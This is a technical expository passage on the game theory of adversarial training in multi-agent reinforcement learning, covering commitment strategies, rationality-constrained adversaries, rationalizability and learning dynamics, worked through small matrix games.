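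A commitment policy can also be part of an equilibrium, as driving on is in chicken. In *On the commitment value and commitment optimal strategies in bimatrix games*, Leonardos and Melolidakis prove that in a non-degenerate matrix game, the best policy to commit to is always part of an equilibrium if it is pure. The adversary then has one strictly best response to it. If the victim had a better reply to that response, it could earn more by playing that reply with a tiny probability, which wouldn't change the adversary's choice. The original policy would then not be the best commitment. For example, D is not the best commitment in the U/D game, because U is a better reply to R and mixing in some U raises the victim's reward from 2 towards 2.5.

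### When the adversary's response jumps

In the U/D game, the adversary's exact best response changes only at p = 1/2, where p is the probability of U, so the second term is zero on both sides of that point. The whole benefit of commitment comes from the jump in the adversary's response there. A victim that follows the slope from p = 0.7 therefore moves to U, while one that starts at p = 0.3 moves up towards 1/2 and gets almost 2.5.

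A learned adversary may respond more gradually. Suppose it plays R with probability

r(p) = 1 / (1 + e^((2p − 1)/0.1)),

so that it usually chooses the better column but is less reliable when the two are nearly equal. The victim's reward is then p + 2r(p). At p = 1/2 the direct slope is +1, as everywhere in this game, but the response term is −10, so the victim moves away from the dominant action. It settles near p = 0.32, where it earns about 2.27. A victim that starts above about p = 0.68 still ends at U, because the adversary there plays L almost regardless of small changes. Even with the total slope, then, whether the victim learns to commit can depend on where training starts.

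The jump also makes ties important. At p = 1/2, both columns earn the adversary 0.5, but the victim gets 2.5 from R and 0.5 from L. Conitzer and Korzhyk follow the usual convention that the adversary breaks ties in the victim's favour, which ensures that a best commitment exists. The victim would lose little without this convention here, because it can play U slightly less often, which makes R strictly better for the adversary.

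A margin that small may not be enough for an adversary that learns by trial and error. At p = 0.49, the adversary gains only 0.02 by choosing R over L, but the victim loses 2 if the adversary chooses L. At p = 0.4, the adversary gains 0.2 by choosing R, while the victim's reward falls only from 2.49 to 2.4.

In some games, no adjustment breaks the tie. In the next game, the adversary gets 1 in every cell, and the table shows only the victim's rewards.

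| | x | y |
|---|---|---|
| **A** | 4 | 0 |
| **B** | 1 | 1 |

Committing to A is worth 4 to the victim if the adversary always breaks ties in the victim's favour. If the adversary always breaks them against the victim, the victim does best by committing to B, which is worth 1. *Leadership with commitment to mixed strategies* (von Stengel and Zamir, 2004) shows that the possible rewards of a player who commits first always form an interval, which here runs from 1 to 4. In most games the interval is a single number. Leonardos and Melolidakis question both ways of breaking ties, since a player interested only in its own reward has no reason to help or harm the other. In training, how the adversary breaks ties could depend on its random starting weights, so the score of a victim that learned A might be due to luck.

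### Whether commitment is irrational

The argument that U is better than D assumes the adversary's action is fixed. If the adversary will see the victim's policy before choosing, the victim is choosing between a policy that leads the adversary to play L and one that leads it to play R. In that larger game, where the victim moves first, playing U exactly half the time is rational because it is the victim's policy in the only subgame perfect equilibrium, where the adversary breaks the tie by playing R. The same policy is strictly dominated in the original game, so the dispute is over which game describes the victim's situation.

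Commitment works only if the victim cannot go back on its policy and the adversary sees that policy before moving (Conitzer, 2016, *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies*). Announcing D is not enough, because the victim would still gain 1 by switching to U, and an adversary that realises this plays L.

A frozen policy under attack meets both conditions. The adversaries that beat KataGo, for example, trained against a fixed copy of the program and could query its network. An attacker with that access can learn the victim's probabilities by playing many episodes, even if it cannot predict any one action. This distinction matters because, as Conitzer points out, committing to a mixture is different from randomly choosing an action and then committing to it. If the adversary in the U/D game saw the result of each coin toss, the victim could not average more than 2.

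The conditions fail if the victim keeps learning with ordinary updates after deployment. While the adversary plays R, the victim's direct slope favours U, so the victim drifts past p = 1/2. The adversary then switches to L, and the players end up in the equilibrium where each gets 1.

They also fail if the other player has never observed the victim. A stranger who expects U will play L, so a victim that plays U half the time gets 0.5, while always playing U would get it 1. Suppose a share s of the players the victim meets have learned its policy and play R, while the rest play L. A victim that plays U with probability 0.49 then gets 0.49 + 2s on average, which exceeds 1 only if s is more than about a quarter. A designer who trains the victim only against adversaries that have adapted to it implicitly assumes that s is 1.

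Game theorists often treat commitment as a change in the rules and apply ordinary equilibrium reasoning to the changed game. Conitzer accepts this, but argues that the best policy to commit to also deserves study as a solution to the original game. One historical reason is that equilibrium policies, security policies and the best policies to commit to coincide in a zero-sum game, so von Neumann's theorem supports extending any of them to other games. Nash equilibrium and commitment are both such extensions.

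Another reason is that the best commitment is easier to compute than a Nash equilibrium. The designer takes each of the adversary's actions in turn and finds the victim's best mixture among those that make that action a best response. In the U/D game, L is a best response if p is at least 1/2, and the victim's reward is then p, which is at most 1. R is a best response if p is at most 1/2, and the reward is then 2 + p, which is at most 2.5. The commitment value is the larger of these, 2.5, assuming the adversary breaks ties in the victim's favour. Each step is a linear program, a kind of optimisation problem that computers solve efficiently even when it is large. No efficient method is known for finding a Nash equilibrium of a general two-player matrix game.

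In a correlated equilibrium, a mediator picks a pair of actions at random and privately recommends one to each player, and neither player can gain by disobeying. Conitzer and Korzhyk show that finding the victim's best commitment is the same problem as finding its best correlated equilibrium, except that only the adversary has to be willing to obey. Dropping the requirement that the victim be willing to obey can't lower the highest reward available to it, so commitment is worth at least as much to the victim as any correlated equilibrium. But without that requirement, the victim's actions may not be in its own interest given what the adversary does.

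Conitzer concedes that the game with an explicit first move may be the easiest way to justify such policies as rational. The choice between the two views has no practical effect in an important class of security games. In a security game, a defender spreads guards over several targets and an attacker chooses one to attack. If guards who can cover a set of targets can also cover any subset of it, every best commitment for the defender is also an equilibrium policy, so the defender can use it without knowing whether the attacker has been watching. The researchers who developed systems for placing checkpoints at Los Angeles airport and assigning air marshals to flights used models of this kind.

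Leonardos and Melolidakis also find support for commitment in the traveller's dilemma. The best commitment gives both players equal rewards and, unlike the equilibrium of 2, is close to the high numbers people name in experiments. They consider it a more acceptable solution than the equilibrium, but acknowledge that nobody has settled which player should get to commit. In the U/D and Cournot examples, each player has a reason to want to go first.

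That is a practical problem if designers train several victims separately, each against adversaries that adapt to it. When two such victims meet, both act as leaders and neither responds to the other. In chicken, both drive on and get −10. In the duopoly, each produces 6, so the price falls to 0 and neither earns anything.

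## Requiring the adversary to be rational

A minimising adversary searches for ways to hurt the victim but may sabotage itself in the process. A best-response adversary never sabotages itself, but it may never test the victim either. Lauffer and colleagues propose a compromise that they call rationality-preserving policy optimization. The adversary still tries to lower the victim's reward, but it may only use policies that are a best response to at least one possible co-policy:

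minimise U_v(π_v, π_a) over π_a, subject to π_a ∈ BR_a(π′_v) for some victim policy π′_v.

BR_a(π′_v) is the set of adversary policies that maximise U_a against π′_v, a hypothetical policy that can differ from π_v, the policy under attack. If the two had to be the same, the adversary would best-respond to the victim and break ties against it. Because they can differ, the adversary can play as a sensible partner of some other player would, and the victim has to cope with that.

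The general definition allows any adversarial objective O_i(π_1, …, π_m), which player i maximises subject to π_i being a best response to some co-policy. In the earlier adversarial diversity example, this constraint stops a pair of players from switching from C to D to become less compatible with the other pair, because D is never a best response.

### The running game under the constraint

Suppose the victim in the running game plays A with probability q. The adversary then gets q from C, 1 − q from D and −1 from E. C is a best response if q ≥ 1/2, D is a best response if q ≤ 1/2, and every mixture of C and D is a best response if q = 1/2. The constraint therefore permits all mixtures of C and D and excludes every policy that ever plays E.

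If the victim plays A, an unconstrained adversary would play E, and the victim would have nothing to learn. The constrained adversary plays D, which would be the right choice with a partner that plays B. The victim gets 0 and can improve by playing B more often. If it plays A with probability p, the adversary can limit its payoff to the smaller of p and 1 − p, which is highest at p = 1/2. Lauffer and colleagues note that this even mixture is the victim's policy in the constrained problem's only equilibrium, and that it earns at least 0.5 against every rational co-policy. Row W, the weakly dominated action on which a victim could get stuck against E, earns 0 against both C and D, so the victim now has a reason to leave it.

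Removing some of the adversary's policies never lowers the reward the victim can guarantee itself. The next table compares the victim's highest guarantee with and without the constraint.

| Game | Adversary actions that pass | Guarantee against any adversary | Guarantee against a rational one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running game | C, D | −1 | 0.5 |
| Safe/Risky | Help | 0 | 10 |
| E always gives both players 1; C and D give at most 0.9 | E | 0.45 | 1 |
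| Chicken | swerve, drive on | −1 | −1 |

Lauffer and colleagues report that the constrained adversary always plays E in the third game. The victim then gets 1 whatever it does, so it again has nothing to learn. This is harmless with a rational partner, but if the partner ever played C by mistake, a victim that had drifted towards B would probably get 0.

The higher guarantees depend on the designer's knowledge of the adversary's rewards. In the Safe/Risky game, Help gives the adversary 5 and Punish gives it 0, so Punish fails the test and the victim learns Risky. The same would happen if Punish gave 4.99, but at 5.01 Help would fail instead and the victim would learn Safe. An error of 0.02 in the designer's estimate can therefore reverse what the victim learns, and a victim that has learned Risky gets −10 if the adversary punishes.

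A designer can also limit the adversary without knowing its rewards. *Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) penalises the adversary for deviating from the policy of the victim's actual partner. The penalty is the KL divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, divided by a risk-aversion parameter τ. In the running game, this penalty does not distinguish sabotage from a sensible alternative. If the victim plays A, the worst case under the penalty multiplies the ratio of the partner's probability of E to its probability of D by e^τ. But if the partner never plays D, the divergence is infinite for any policy that does, so the victim never has to prepare for D.

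### Why nothing changes in zero-sum games

In a zero-sum game, the constraint has no effect. Take any victim policy π_v, and let m be an adversary policy that minimises U_v(π_v, m) without any constraint.

1. Since U_a = −U_v, m also maximises the adversary's own reward against π_v.
2. So m is a best response to π_v.
3. Setting π′_v = π_v therefore satisfies the constraint.

The rationality constraint does not change the solutions to the adversary's problem, whatever the victim's policy, because every solution of the unconstrained problem satisfies the constraint and excluding other policies cannot produce a better one. Lauffer and colleagues conclude that their version of adversarial training strictly generalises the ordinary one. An adversary can satisfy the constraint even if its behaviour looks absurd. In You Shall Not Pass, for example, lying on the ground was a good response to a runner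 that fell over when it saw this.

Most of this carries over to weakly unilaterally competitive games, where a change that helps the adversary never helps the victim. Every best response to π_v then minimises U_v and passes the test, so the constrained adversary can push the victim's reward as low as it could without the constraint. The only minimising policies the constraint can exclude are those that lower the adversary's own reward without lowering the victim's any further.

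### Threats that pass the test

The constraint also has no effect in chicken, although the game is not zero-sum. Every mixture of swerving and driving on is a best response to a victim that swerves with probability 0.9, so all the adversary's policies satisfy the constraint. The constrained adversary then always drives on, as an unconstrained one does, and the victim learns to swerve. Lauffer and colleagues report the same result for both methods.

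If the victim starts by driving on, both players get −10 until the victim learns to swerve. Until then, the adversary is acting against its own interest, since it could get −1 by swerving. The constraint still allows this, because it only requires that driving on be a best response to some victim. It therefore doesn't rule out all self-sabotage.

In chicken, the threat at least becomes rational once the victim has learned to swerve, but in other games it may never become rational. In matching pennies with a penalty, R is the adversary's best response to a victim that plays L, so the constraint allows it. The constrained adversary therefore always plays R, and the victim learns to play R too, just as it does without the constraint. But a self-interested adversary would play L against that victim.

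### A mixed-motive game

The two players can also mix for different reasons, as in the earlier game from Lauffer and colleagues with two unequal ways to coordinate. The victim's reward is listed first.

| | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 3, 2 | 0, 0 | −1, −1 |
| **B** | 1, 1 | 2, 3 | −1, −1 |

Both players want to coordinate, but the victim prefers A–C and the adversary prefers B–D. E is never a best response. If the victim plays A with probability p, the adversary gets 1 + p from C and 3 − 3p from D. These payoffs are equal at p = 1/2, so every mixture of C and D is a best response to an even mixture of A and B and therefore meets the rationality requirement.

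The victim gets 1 + 2p against C and 2 − 2p against D. The smaller of these is highest when they are equal, at p = 1/4, so the victim can guarantee itself at most 1.5 against a rational adversary, by playing A a quarter of the time and B three quarters of the time. An even mixture would guarantee only 1, because the adversary could always play D.

Let c be the probability that the adversary plays C. The victim gets 3c from A and 2 − c from B, so the adversary keeps the victim indifferent by playing C and D equally often. In the constrained equilibrium, therefore, only the adversary mixes evenly. Lauffer and colleagues write that their method converges on "a uniform mixture across the two rational policies". This fits the calculation if the two policies are the adversary's C and D, but not if they are the victim's A and B. The distinction doesn't matter in the running game, where both players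 mix evenly.

Even here the adversary gives up some of its own reward. Against the trained victim, it would get 2.25 from D and 1.25 from C, so mixing them equally earns it 1.75. A self-interested adversary would play D, and the victim would still get 1.5. For this security, the victim gives up the higher rewards it would get from coordinating, which are 2 on B–D and 3 on A–C.

### Best responses to a victim that nobody would train

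The constraint places no condition on the hypothetical victim π′_v, so an adversary can justify a harmful action by positing a victim that behaves absurdly. Suppose the victim in the Safe/Risky game has a third action, Insult.

| | Help | Punish |
|---|---|---|
| **Risky** | 10, 5 | −10, 0 |
| **Safe** | 1, 5 | 0, 0 |
| **Insult** | −20, 0 | −20, 5 |

No sensible victim would play Insult, which is far worse than Safe in both columns. But Punish is the adversary's best response to Insult, so Punish now satisfies the rationality constraint. The constrained adversary therefore plays Punish, and the victim learns Safe and gets 0, as it did without the constraint. If Insult were not in the game, the victim would have learned Risky and gotten 10 against the same self-interested adversary.

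Rationalizability closes this gap by requiring the adversary to have a reason to expect the policy it is responding to. Elimination removes Insult first, then Punish and then Safe. But this requirement would break the proof for zero-sum games. That proof uses the victim's current policy as π′_v, and a victim mid-training, or a flawed one under attack, may be playing a dominated policy. An adversary limited to rationalizable policies might have to ignore the best way of exploiting it. A designer measuring a frozen victim's exploitability would then underestimate it.

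### Ties that let sabotage through

A best response need not be strictly better than the alternatives. If the victim has an action that makes the adversary's choice irrelevant, every adversary policy is a best response to that action. Add such an action to the running game, with both players again receiving the number in the cell:

| | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| **B** | 0 | 1 | −1 |
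| **Quit** | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The adversary gets 0 from every column against a victim that quits, so E passes the test. The constrained adversary can then play E against any victim that does not quit. The victim learns to quit and gets 0, although it could have averaged 0.5 with any partner that plays C or D.

Requiring rationalizability would not help in this case. Quitting and E are best responses to each other, so both are rationalizable and together they form a Nash equilibrium. If quitting gave both players −2 instead, the victim would never quit, and elimination would remove Quit and then E. But the original constraint would still allow E, so the victim could get at most −1, and A and B would be equally good.

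The problem arises in STORM, the coin-collecting game that Lauffer and colleagues used in their experiments. If the partner collects no coins, every adversary policy earns 0, so collecting none is a best response to a partner that also collects none. The constraint as written therefore permits the same sabotage that ruined the unconstrained attacks in STORM. The constrained adversaries did not sabotage the game, so something in their training must have prevented it. Lauffer and colleagues used a small bonus for random behaviour in STORM, which may have helped by discouraging policies from ruling out any action completely.

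Game theorists have met the same difficulty with rationalizability, which can also allow weakly dominated policies. Hillas and Kohlberg (1996), in *Foundations of Strategic Equilibrium*, suggest making caution part of the meaning of rationality. They call a choice admissibly rational against a belief if it is optimal against each of a series of beliefs that approach that one and that give every possibility some weight. Applied to the adversary, this gives a stricter constraint:

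π_a ∈ BR_a(π′_v) for some π′_v that gives every action a positive probability.

In the game with Quit, suppose π′_v plays A with probability a and B with probability b, both above zero. The adversary then gets a from C, b from D and −(a + b) from E, so E is never a best response, however likely the victim is to quit. In a game with several steps, π′_v has to give every action a positive probability in every situation. In STORM, such a partner sometimes collects coins, so an adversary that never collects any is no longer best-responding.

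For any weakly dominated policy, some alternative does at least as well against every victim action and better against at least one. When every victim action has positive probability, that alternative earns more on average. In a finite two-player game, the policies that pass the stricter test are exactly those that are not weakly dominated.

The stricter test also leaves the victim's worst case unchanged in a finite zero-sum game. If the adversary's best attack is weakly dominated, some undominated policy gives the adversary at least as much reward against every victim. Because the game is zero-sum, the victim does no better against that policy than against the original attack, so the adversary can use the undominated policy instead.

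A designer might want to rule out both the adversary that plays E because the victim might quit and the one that punishes because the victim might insult it. Pearce proposed a stronger form of rationalizability for players who are cautious as well as rational. As Hillas and Kohlberg describe it, the procedure removes strictly dominated strategies until none are left, then removes all weakly dominated ones in a single round, and repeats. They object that the outcome can depend on the order in which weakly dominated strategies are removed, and that fixing any order means assuming some of them are much less likely than others.

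The only strengthening they find well motivated is to remove weakly dominated strategies for one round, then strictly dominated ones for as many rounds as necessary. This handles both examples. In the game with Quit, the first round removes E, and the next removes Quit because an even mixture of A and B earns 0.5 against both remaining columns. In the game with Insult, the first round removes Insult, and later rounds remove Punish and Safe. The drawback, as with rationalizability, is that the adversary may be unable to exploit a victim that currently plays a dominated policy.

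### When the constrained game has no equilibrium

The constraint can also exclude a mixture while allowing every action in it. In the next game, the victim's reward again comes first.

| | L | R | M |
|---|---|---|---|
| **U** | 1, 4 | 0, 0 | 1, 3 |
| **D** | 0, 0 | 1, 4 | 1, 3 |

If the victim plays U with probability p, the adversary gets 4p from L, 4 − 4p from R and 3 from M. L is a best response if p is at least 3/4, R if p is at most 1/4, and M in between. All three actions therefore satisfy the constraint, as do mixtures of L with M and of R with M. But L and R are never both best responses to the same victim, because they earn the same amount only at p = 1/2, where each earns 2 and M earns 3. An adversary that tosses a coin between L and R gets 2 on average whatever the victim does, so M strictly dominates this mixture and the constraint excludes it.

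The adversary needs only this mixture. Without the constraint, the players would behave as in matching pennies, because M is never worse for the victim than L or R. The victim would mix U and D equally, the adversary would mix L and R equally, and the victim would get 0.5.

With the constraint, the adversary plays R if p is above 1/2 and L if p is below 1/2. At exactly 1/2 it can play either, but it cannot mix them. The victim's best response to R is always D, and the adversary then switches to L. The victim's best response to L is always U, and the adversary then switches back to R. So no pair of policies is stable, and even an algorithm that solved each player's problem perfectly would keep cycling.

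The minimax theorem fails here because the adversary can no longer mix its permitted policies freely. A victim that commits first can guarantee itself 0.5 by playing p = 1/2. But if the adversary commits first to a permitted policy, the victim can get 1 by playing U against L, D against R, and either one against M. The running game and the mixed-motive game avoid this problem because the mixture the adversary needs in those games happens to be a best response to an even mixture by the victim.

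A population of adversaries restores the equilibrium. Suppose the designer keeps one adversary that always plays L and another that always plays R, and picks one with equal probability before each episode. Each is rational, since L is a best response for a player that expects U and R is a best response for a player that expects D. The victim gets 0.5 from every policy, so it has no reason to move from p = 1/2. At p = 1/2, L and R are equally bad for the victim, so the designer has no reason to change the population either.

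The same repair works in any finite matrix game. If a mixed policy is a best response to some co-policy, each action in the mixture is also a best response to that co-policy. The designer can therefore remove the actions that are never a best response and let a population use the rest in any proportions. The minimax theorem then applies to the victim's rewards in the smaller game. The population cannot reduce the victim's guarantee, because an average over permitted actions is never worse for the victim than the worst permitted action.

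In a single play of a matrix game, the victim cannot tell whether it is facing one player that randomises between L and R or a random member of this population. Only the first would be irrational. Someone who expects the victim to meet many strangers, each with its own expectations, has reason to train it against the population, even though no single rational player would behave like the population's average.

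## Constraints on the victim, and what each one rules out

The rationality constraint applies only to the adversary. Lauffer and colleagues argue that the victim needs no such constraint because it already trains to maximise its own reward. The proof is that a policy that maximises U_v against the training adversary π_a is a best response to π_a, and therefore to at least one possible co-policy.

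Unless the victim treats π_a as fixed, optimises exactly and has finished training, it can end up with a policy that no belief about the adversary would justify.

### How a reward-maximising victim can be irrational

A victim that anticipates the adversary's response treats π_a as dependent on its own policy. In the U/D game, it learns to play U slightly less than half the time, even though always playing U would earn more whichever column the adversary plays.

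Inexact optimisation does less damage. Suppose an alternative m beats action d by at least Δ in every column, and the victim plays d with probability x. Switching from d to m would raise the victim's reward by at least xΔ. If the victim is within ε of the best reward it could get against its current adversary, x is at most ε/Δ. In the U/D game, Δ is 1, so a victim within 0.05 of its best reward plays D at most 5% of the time.

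Small errors matter more for actions that take several rounds to eliminate. In an approximate correlated equilibrium, no player can gain more than ε by disobeying the mediator. Such an equilibrium can consist entirely of actions that iterated elimination would remove, unless ε is exponentially small in the number of actions (Wang, Kong and colleagues, 2022, *Learning Rationalizable Equilibria in Multiplayer Games*).

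Cycling causes a different problem, which is that an average of best responses can be strictly dominated. Suppose the adversary shows heads or tails, and the victim gets 4 for a correct guess, 0 for a wrong one and 3 for declining to guess. The adversary loses whatever the victim gains. If each player best-responds to the other's last policy, the victim alternates between guessing heads and guessing tails. Each version is a best response to the adversary it trained with. But if the designer deploys their average, the victim guesses at random and gets an average of 2, so declining strictly dominates its policy. Fictitious play avoids this, because the victim declines once the adversary's past choices are reasonably balanced.

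Having no regret in training does not rule out dominated play either. Many learning algorithms guarantee no regret in the long run, meaning that their average reward is at least what the best single action would have earned. Suppose the victim earns 3 for matching the adversary's coin and 0 for mismatching it, and can also make either guess in a wasteful way that lowers its reward by 1. If the adversary alternates between heads and tails and the victim always matches it wastefully, the victim earns 2 per round. Always guessing heads, or always guessing tails, would have earned an average of 1.5, so the victim has no regret, yet every action it played was strictly dominated. *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy* (Piliouras, Gemp and colleagues, 2026) constructs no-regret algorithms whose play converges to strictly dominated actions for all players.

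A stricter measure, swap regret, detects this by measuring how much the victim would have gained by replacing every use of one action with another. Here the gain is 1 per round, from dropping the waste. But Piliouras and colleagues also show that learners with very low swap regret can still change strategy chaotically in small games, so a snapshot of the victim need not be a best response to the adversary it faces at that moment.

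### A best response to the current adversary

The most direct fix is to require the victim's policy π_v to be a best response to π_a, the adversary's policy at the end of training: π_v ∈ BR_v(π_a). This rules out every strictly dominated policy, because the policy that dominates it would earn more against π_a.

A designer can test the requirement by freezing the adversary and training a new victim against it. In the U/D game, the anticipating victim plays U with probability 0.49, and the adversary plays R. A new victim would learn to always play U and get 3 instead of 2.49, so the original victim fails the test. If the designer then enforces the requirement to rule out this dominated policy, the victim switches to always playing U, the adversary switches to L, and the victim's reward falls from 2.49 to 1.

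In a repeated game, the result depends on whether the designer applies the requirement to each round or to the whole interaction. *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude* (Nisan and Zerah, 2026) discusses simulations by Calvano and colleagues in which two sellers set prices by Q-learning, which estimates the future reward from each action in each situation. The sellers could see each other's last price. They usually learned to keep prices high, and typically captured about 70% of the extra profit a monopoly would bring.

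Neither seller had to anticipate how the other would learn. A price cut raised a seller's immediate profit but later left both earning less, and Q-learning takes such later losses into account. A victim with the ordinary update can likewise learn to give up immediate gains if the adversary reacts to its moves within an episode. Its policy for the whole episode may be a best response even though its action in each round is not. If the designer required a best response in every round, the victim would lose the benefits of cooperation as well as those of collusion.

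This requirement also depends on the adversary being worth responding to. For example, Safe is a best response to an adversary that always punishes, and W to one that always plays E.

### A best response to some adversary

A weaker requirement is that π_v be a best response to at least one adversary policy, whether or not the victim ever trained against it. Lauffer and colleagues apply the same test to the adversary. In a finite two-player game, this requirement excludes exactly the strictly dominated policies, by Pearce's result.

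The designer can measure how badly a policy fails:

margin(π_v) = min over q of max over m of [U_v(m, q) − U_v(π_v, q)].

Here q is the adversary policy against which π_v comes closest to being a best response, and m is the victim's best alternative against q. The margin is zero if π_v is a best response to some adversary policy. Otherwise it is the largest amount by which a single alternative is guaranteed to beat π_v, whatever the adversary plays. In the U/D game, a victim that plays U with probability p has a margin of 1 − p, so it meets the constraint only if it always plays U.

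An anticipating victim can keep some of its commitments under this requirement. The Cournot leader's output of 6 passes because it is the best response to an adversary that produces nothing. Playing L with probability 0.49 in matching pennies with a penalty passes because every victim policy is a best response to an adversary that mixes evenly. Safe passes because it is a best response to Punish. The requirement doesn't take the adversary's rewards into account, so the output of 6 and Safe pass even though a self-interested adversary would always produce something in response to a rational victim and would never play Punish.

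### A best response to rational adversaries

Rationalizability takes the adversary's rewards into account. It excludes Safe because Punish is never in the adversary's interest. In the Cournot game, it also excludes the leader's output.

Suppose each firm can produce between 0 and 12 units. Profit is linear in the other firm's output, so a firm's best response depends only on the average output it expects from the other firm. If that average is q, the best response is 6 − q/2. In each round, a firm keeps only the quantities that are best responses to a quantity the other firm might still produce.

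| Round | Quantities that remain |
|---|---|
| Start | 0 to 12 |
| 1 | 0 to 6 |
| 2 | 3 to 6 |
| 3 | 3 to 4.5 |
| 4 | 3.75 to 4.5 |
| 5 | 3.75 to 4.125 |
| 6 | 3.9375 to 4.125 |

The range halves each time because

(6 − q/2) − 4 = −(q − 4)/2.

A best response is therefore on the opposite side of 4 from the output it responds to, and half as far from 4. After ten rounds the range is about 0.01 wide, and only 4 survives every round.

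The leader's output of 6 survives two rounds because two other outputs have to be ruled out first. The victim would produce 6 if it expected the adversary to produce 0, and the adversary would produce 0 if it expected the victim to produce 12. But the victim would not produce 12 whatever it expected, since no best response exceeds 6.

With a second adversary in the market, elimination stops after the first round. The two adversaries' combined output can still be anywhere from 0 to 12, so every quantity from 0 to 6 remains a best response, including the leader's 6.

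The next table shows the most an anticipating victim can get under each requirement, assuming the adversary best-responds and breaks ties in the victim's favour. If the victim must respond to the current adversary, the players end up in equilibrium.

| Game | No constraint | Best response to some adversary | Rationalizable | Best response to current adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U/D | 2.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
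| Cournot | 18 | 18 | 16 | 16 |
| Matching pennies with a penalty | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1.5 |
| Chicken | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Rationalizability leaves the commitment in matching pennies alone because elimination removes nothing there.

### Learning rationalizable policies from samples

A designer needs both players' reward tables to eliminate actions directly. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) points out that players who see only their own rewards cannot use elimination as a learning method.

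Such players can instead keep best-responding to each other's last action, which Bernheim proved leads to rationalizable play. Wang and colleagues show how many rounds this takes from any starting pair of actions. A best response can be eliminated only after the action it responds to has been eliminated, so if an action survives k rounds of elimination, a best response to it survives at least k + 1. If elimination takes L rounds in total, both players have rationalizable actions after L rounds of best responses.

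With noisy rewards, the players have to try each action many times to find the best one. For rewards between 0 and 1, Wang and colleagues use

16 ln(LNA/δ) / Δ²

tries per action in each round, where N is the number of players, A is the number of actions each has, Δ is the smallest margin of domination they need to detect, and δ is the acceptable probability of failure. In the Safe/Risky game, elimination takes two rounds, and the smaller margin is 0.45 once the rewards are rescaled. For 95% confidence, the players therefore need about 400 tries of each action in each round, or about 3,200 plays altogether.

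The resulting pair of actions may still be bad. In the running game, suppose the victim starts with A and the adversary with D. The victim switches to B just as the adversary switches to C, then both switch back, and they get 0 forever. Wang and colleagues therefore use the rationalizable pair only as a starting point for a second algorithm, which shifts probability towards actions that have earned more. In a two-player zero-sum game, this produces an approximate Nash equilibrium that contains only rationalizable actions.

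Wu, Xu and Yao (2021), in *Multi-Agent Learning for Iterative Dominance Elimination*, prove that a broad class of standard no-regret algorithms can need exponentially many rounds of play to drop every iteratively dominated action, because old rewards keep influencing the learner. In the Safe/Risky game, for example, suppose the adversary punishes for the first 900 episodes and then always helps. A victim that compares average rewards over the whole history prefers Safe until Help makes up more than 10/19 of that history, which takes another 1,000 episodes. If the game needs a further round of elimination, the new rewards have to outweigh those from all 1,900 episodes, so the time needed roughly doubles with each round of elimination.

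Wu and colleagues fix this with an algorithm that gradually forgets old rewards. When all players use it, the number of rounds grows only polynomially, and the guarantee covers the players' latest policies instead of an average of past ones. This is useful because neural networks are hard to average. However, forgetting has a drawback in adversarial training, because averaging over past opponents stops fictitious play from cycling.

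Mean-based algorithms also reach rationalizable play, with no stated limit on how long they take. They give little probability to any action whose average past reward is clearly below the best. Durmann and Kleber (2026), in *Mean-based algorithms*, report a theorem that, if all players in a finite matrix game use such algorithms, their policies converge almost surely to rationalizable actions. They also prove that, if a player sees only the reward of the action it took, the difference in average reward it can reliably act on shrinks no faster than 1/√t after t rounds. To detect a difference one tenth as large, the player needs about a hundred times as many rounds.

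Nisan and Zerah require less of the learner, only that it stop using an action if some other single action would have done better in almost every past round. Fictitious play, mean-based algorithms and algorithms with no swap regret all do this. When all players learn this way, they almost entirely stop playing actions that iterated elimination removes, provided a single action dominates each removed action. The proof does not cover domination by a mixture. In the earlier betting game, where only a mixture dominates abstaining, a victim could meet Nisan and Zerah's condition and still abstain.

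All these guarantees assume that the adversary also learns from its own rewards. A minimising adversary in the Safe/Risky game never stops punishing the victim, so the victim would learn to play Safe under the same algorithms.

### Giving every adversary action some probability

Elimination removes W from the running example only because the designer knows that E is bad for the adversary. A cautious victim rejects W without that knowledge, because its policy π_v must be a best response to a belief that gives every adversary action positive probability. Under such a belief, A's expected payoff exceeds W's by the probability of C.

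Caution also excludes some rationalizable policies, such as the robot's plan to block the corridor, which is optimal only if the other robot is certain to stay out.

A weakly dominated policy is justified only by a very precise belief. W is a best response only if the victim is certain that the adversary will play E, while A is a best response whenever C is at least as likely as D. *On the commitment value and commitment optimal strategies in bimatrix games* cites a general result by von Stengel and Zamir that the beliefs justifying a policy fill a region with positive volume in the space of all beliefs if and only if the policy is not weakly dominated.

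In training, the designer can force the adversary to take every action with at least a small probability. But the smaller that probability, the longer the victim takes to learn from the rare actions. If the adversary plays C and D with probability 0.01 each and E otherwise, A earns only 0.01 more than W on average. A learner that tries A and W in separate episodes needs roughly 2,700 episodes of each before the expected difference is twice its standard error.

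Requiring the victim to be cautious does not rule out Safe, because a victim that expects help 40% of the time and punishment 60% of the time is cautious and still prefers Safe. To rule out Safe, the designer would also have to require the victim to expect help more than 10/19 of the time, and the designer can't justify that requirement without some knowledge of the adversary's rewards.

### Situations that training never reaches

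In a game with several steps, the adversary can prevent the victim from learning about later ones. Suppose the adversary first chooses whether to stop, which gives both players −1, or to continue. If it continues, the victim chooses between left, which gives both players 1, and right, which gives both 0. A minimising adversary always stops, so the victim never gets to choose. A self-interested adversary would continue, and the victim might go right because its network initially favoured that choice.

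The reason is visible in the slope that reinforcement learning follows. For the probability of action a in situation s, it is

∂U_v/∂π_v(a|s) = d(s) · Q(s, a),

where d(s) is the expected number of visits to s, discounted if later rewards are, and Q(s, a) is the expected reward from taking a there and following the current policies afterwards. If the adversary always ends the game before s, then d(s) is zero and the victim learns nothing about s, however large the difference between its actions.

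The strictest requirement is that the victim best-respond in every situation that some sequence of moves could reach. Caution about the adversary is not enough to ensure this, for two reasons. First, the victim's own earlier moves may keep it away from a situation, so its choice there never affects its expected reward. Second, forced mistakes rarely lead deep into a game. If a situation arises only after three mistakes, each with probability 0.01, the victim sees it on average once in a million episodes.

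Starting some episodes from later positions avoids both problems. KataGo's developer did this with positions from cyclic attacks. The designer then has to decide how the adversary plays from those positions. If the adversary minimises the victim's reward, the victim learns to secure what reward it can from each position. If the adversary pursues its own reward, the victim learns to respond to self-interested play.

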